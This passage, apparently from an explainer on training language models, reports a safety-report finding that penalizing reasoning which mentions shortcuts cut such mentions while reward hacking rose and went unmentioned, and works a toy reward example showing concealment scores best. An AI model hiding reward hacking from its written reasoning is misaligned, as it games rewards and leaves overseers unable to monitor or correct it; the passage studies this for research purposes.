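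Cacioli did not test the model with pages that contradicted its answers. Under the threshold rule described earlier, a system should keep the answers rated 95% if about half of such pages are right, but if 90% of the pages are right, it should follow the page whatever the rating.

### When a penalty changes the report but not the behaviour

Training can also make a model's writing less informative. A passage from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model and looked for reward hacking, which means getting credit without doing the task as intended.

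During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts increased in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, presumably from whatever graded it, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

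Such pressure can backfire if it penalizes the model for mentioning shortcuts. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, mentioning the shortcut loses half a point, and an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. The model therefore scores highest by continuing to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

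The Brier penalty depends on both the model's stated confidence and whether its answer is right. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore earns its best average reward by reporting 60%, even if the trainer would prefer another number. A penalty on unwelcome reasoning depends only on whether the text matches what the trainer wants to read, so a model can avoid it by leaving that reasoning out.

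The same mistake would be easy to make with knowledge conflicts. If graders preferred leaflets without remarks such as "this page contradicts most research", a model could learn to adopt the page's claim silently. CR-DPO avoids this because it trains the model to prefer explanations that support the right source, whether that is the page or the model's memory. But it doesn't reward the model for reporting why it chose that source.

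Rewarding truthful reasons is harder than rewarding truthful confidence, because an answer key doesn't record what caused an answer. Experimenters can partly identify the cause by running the same question many times with and without the page and measuring how much the page changed the answer. They could then reward the model for reporting that influence accurately, but none of these training studies did.
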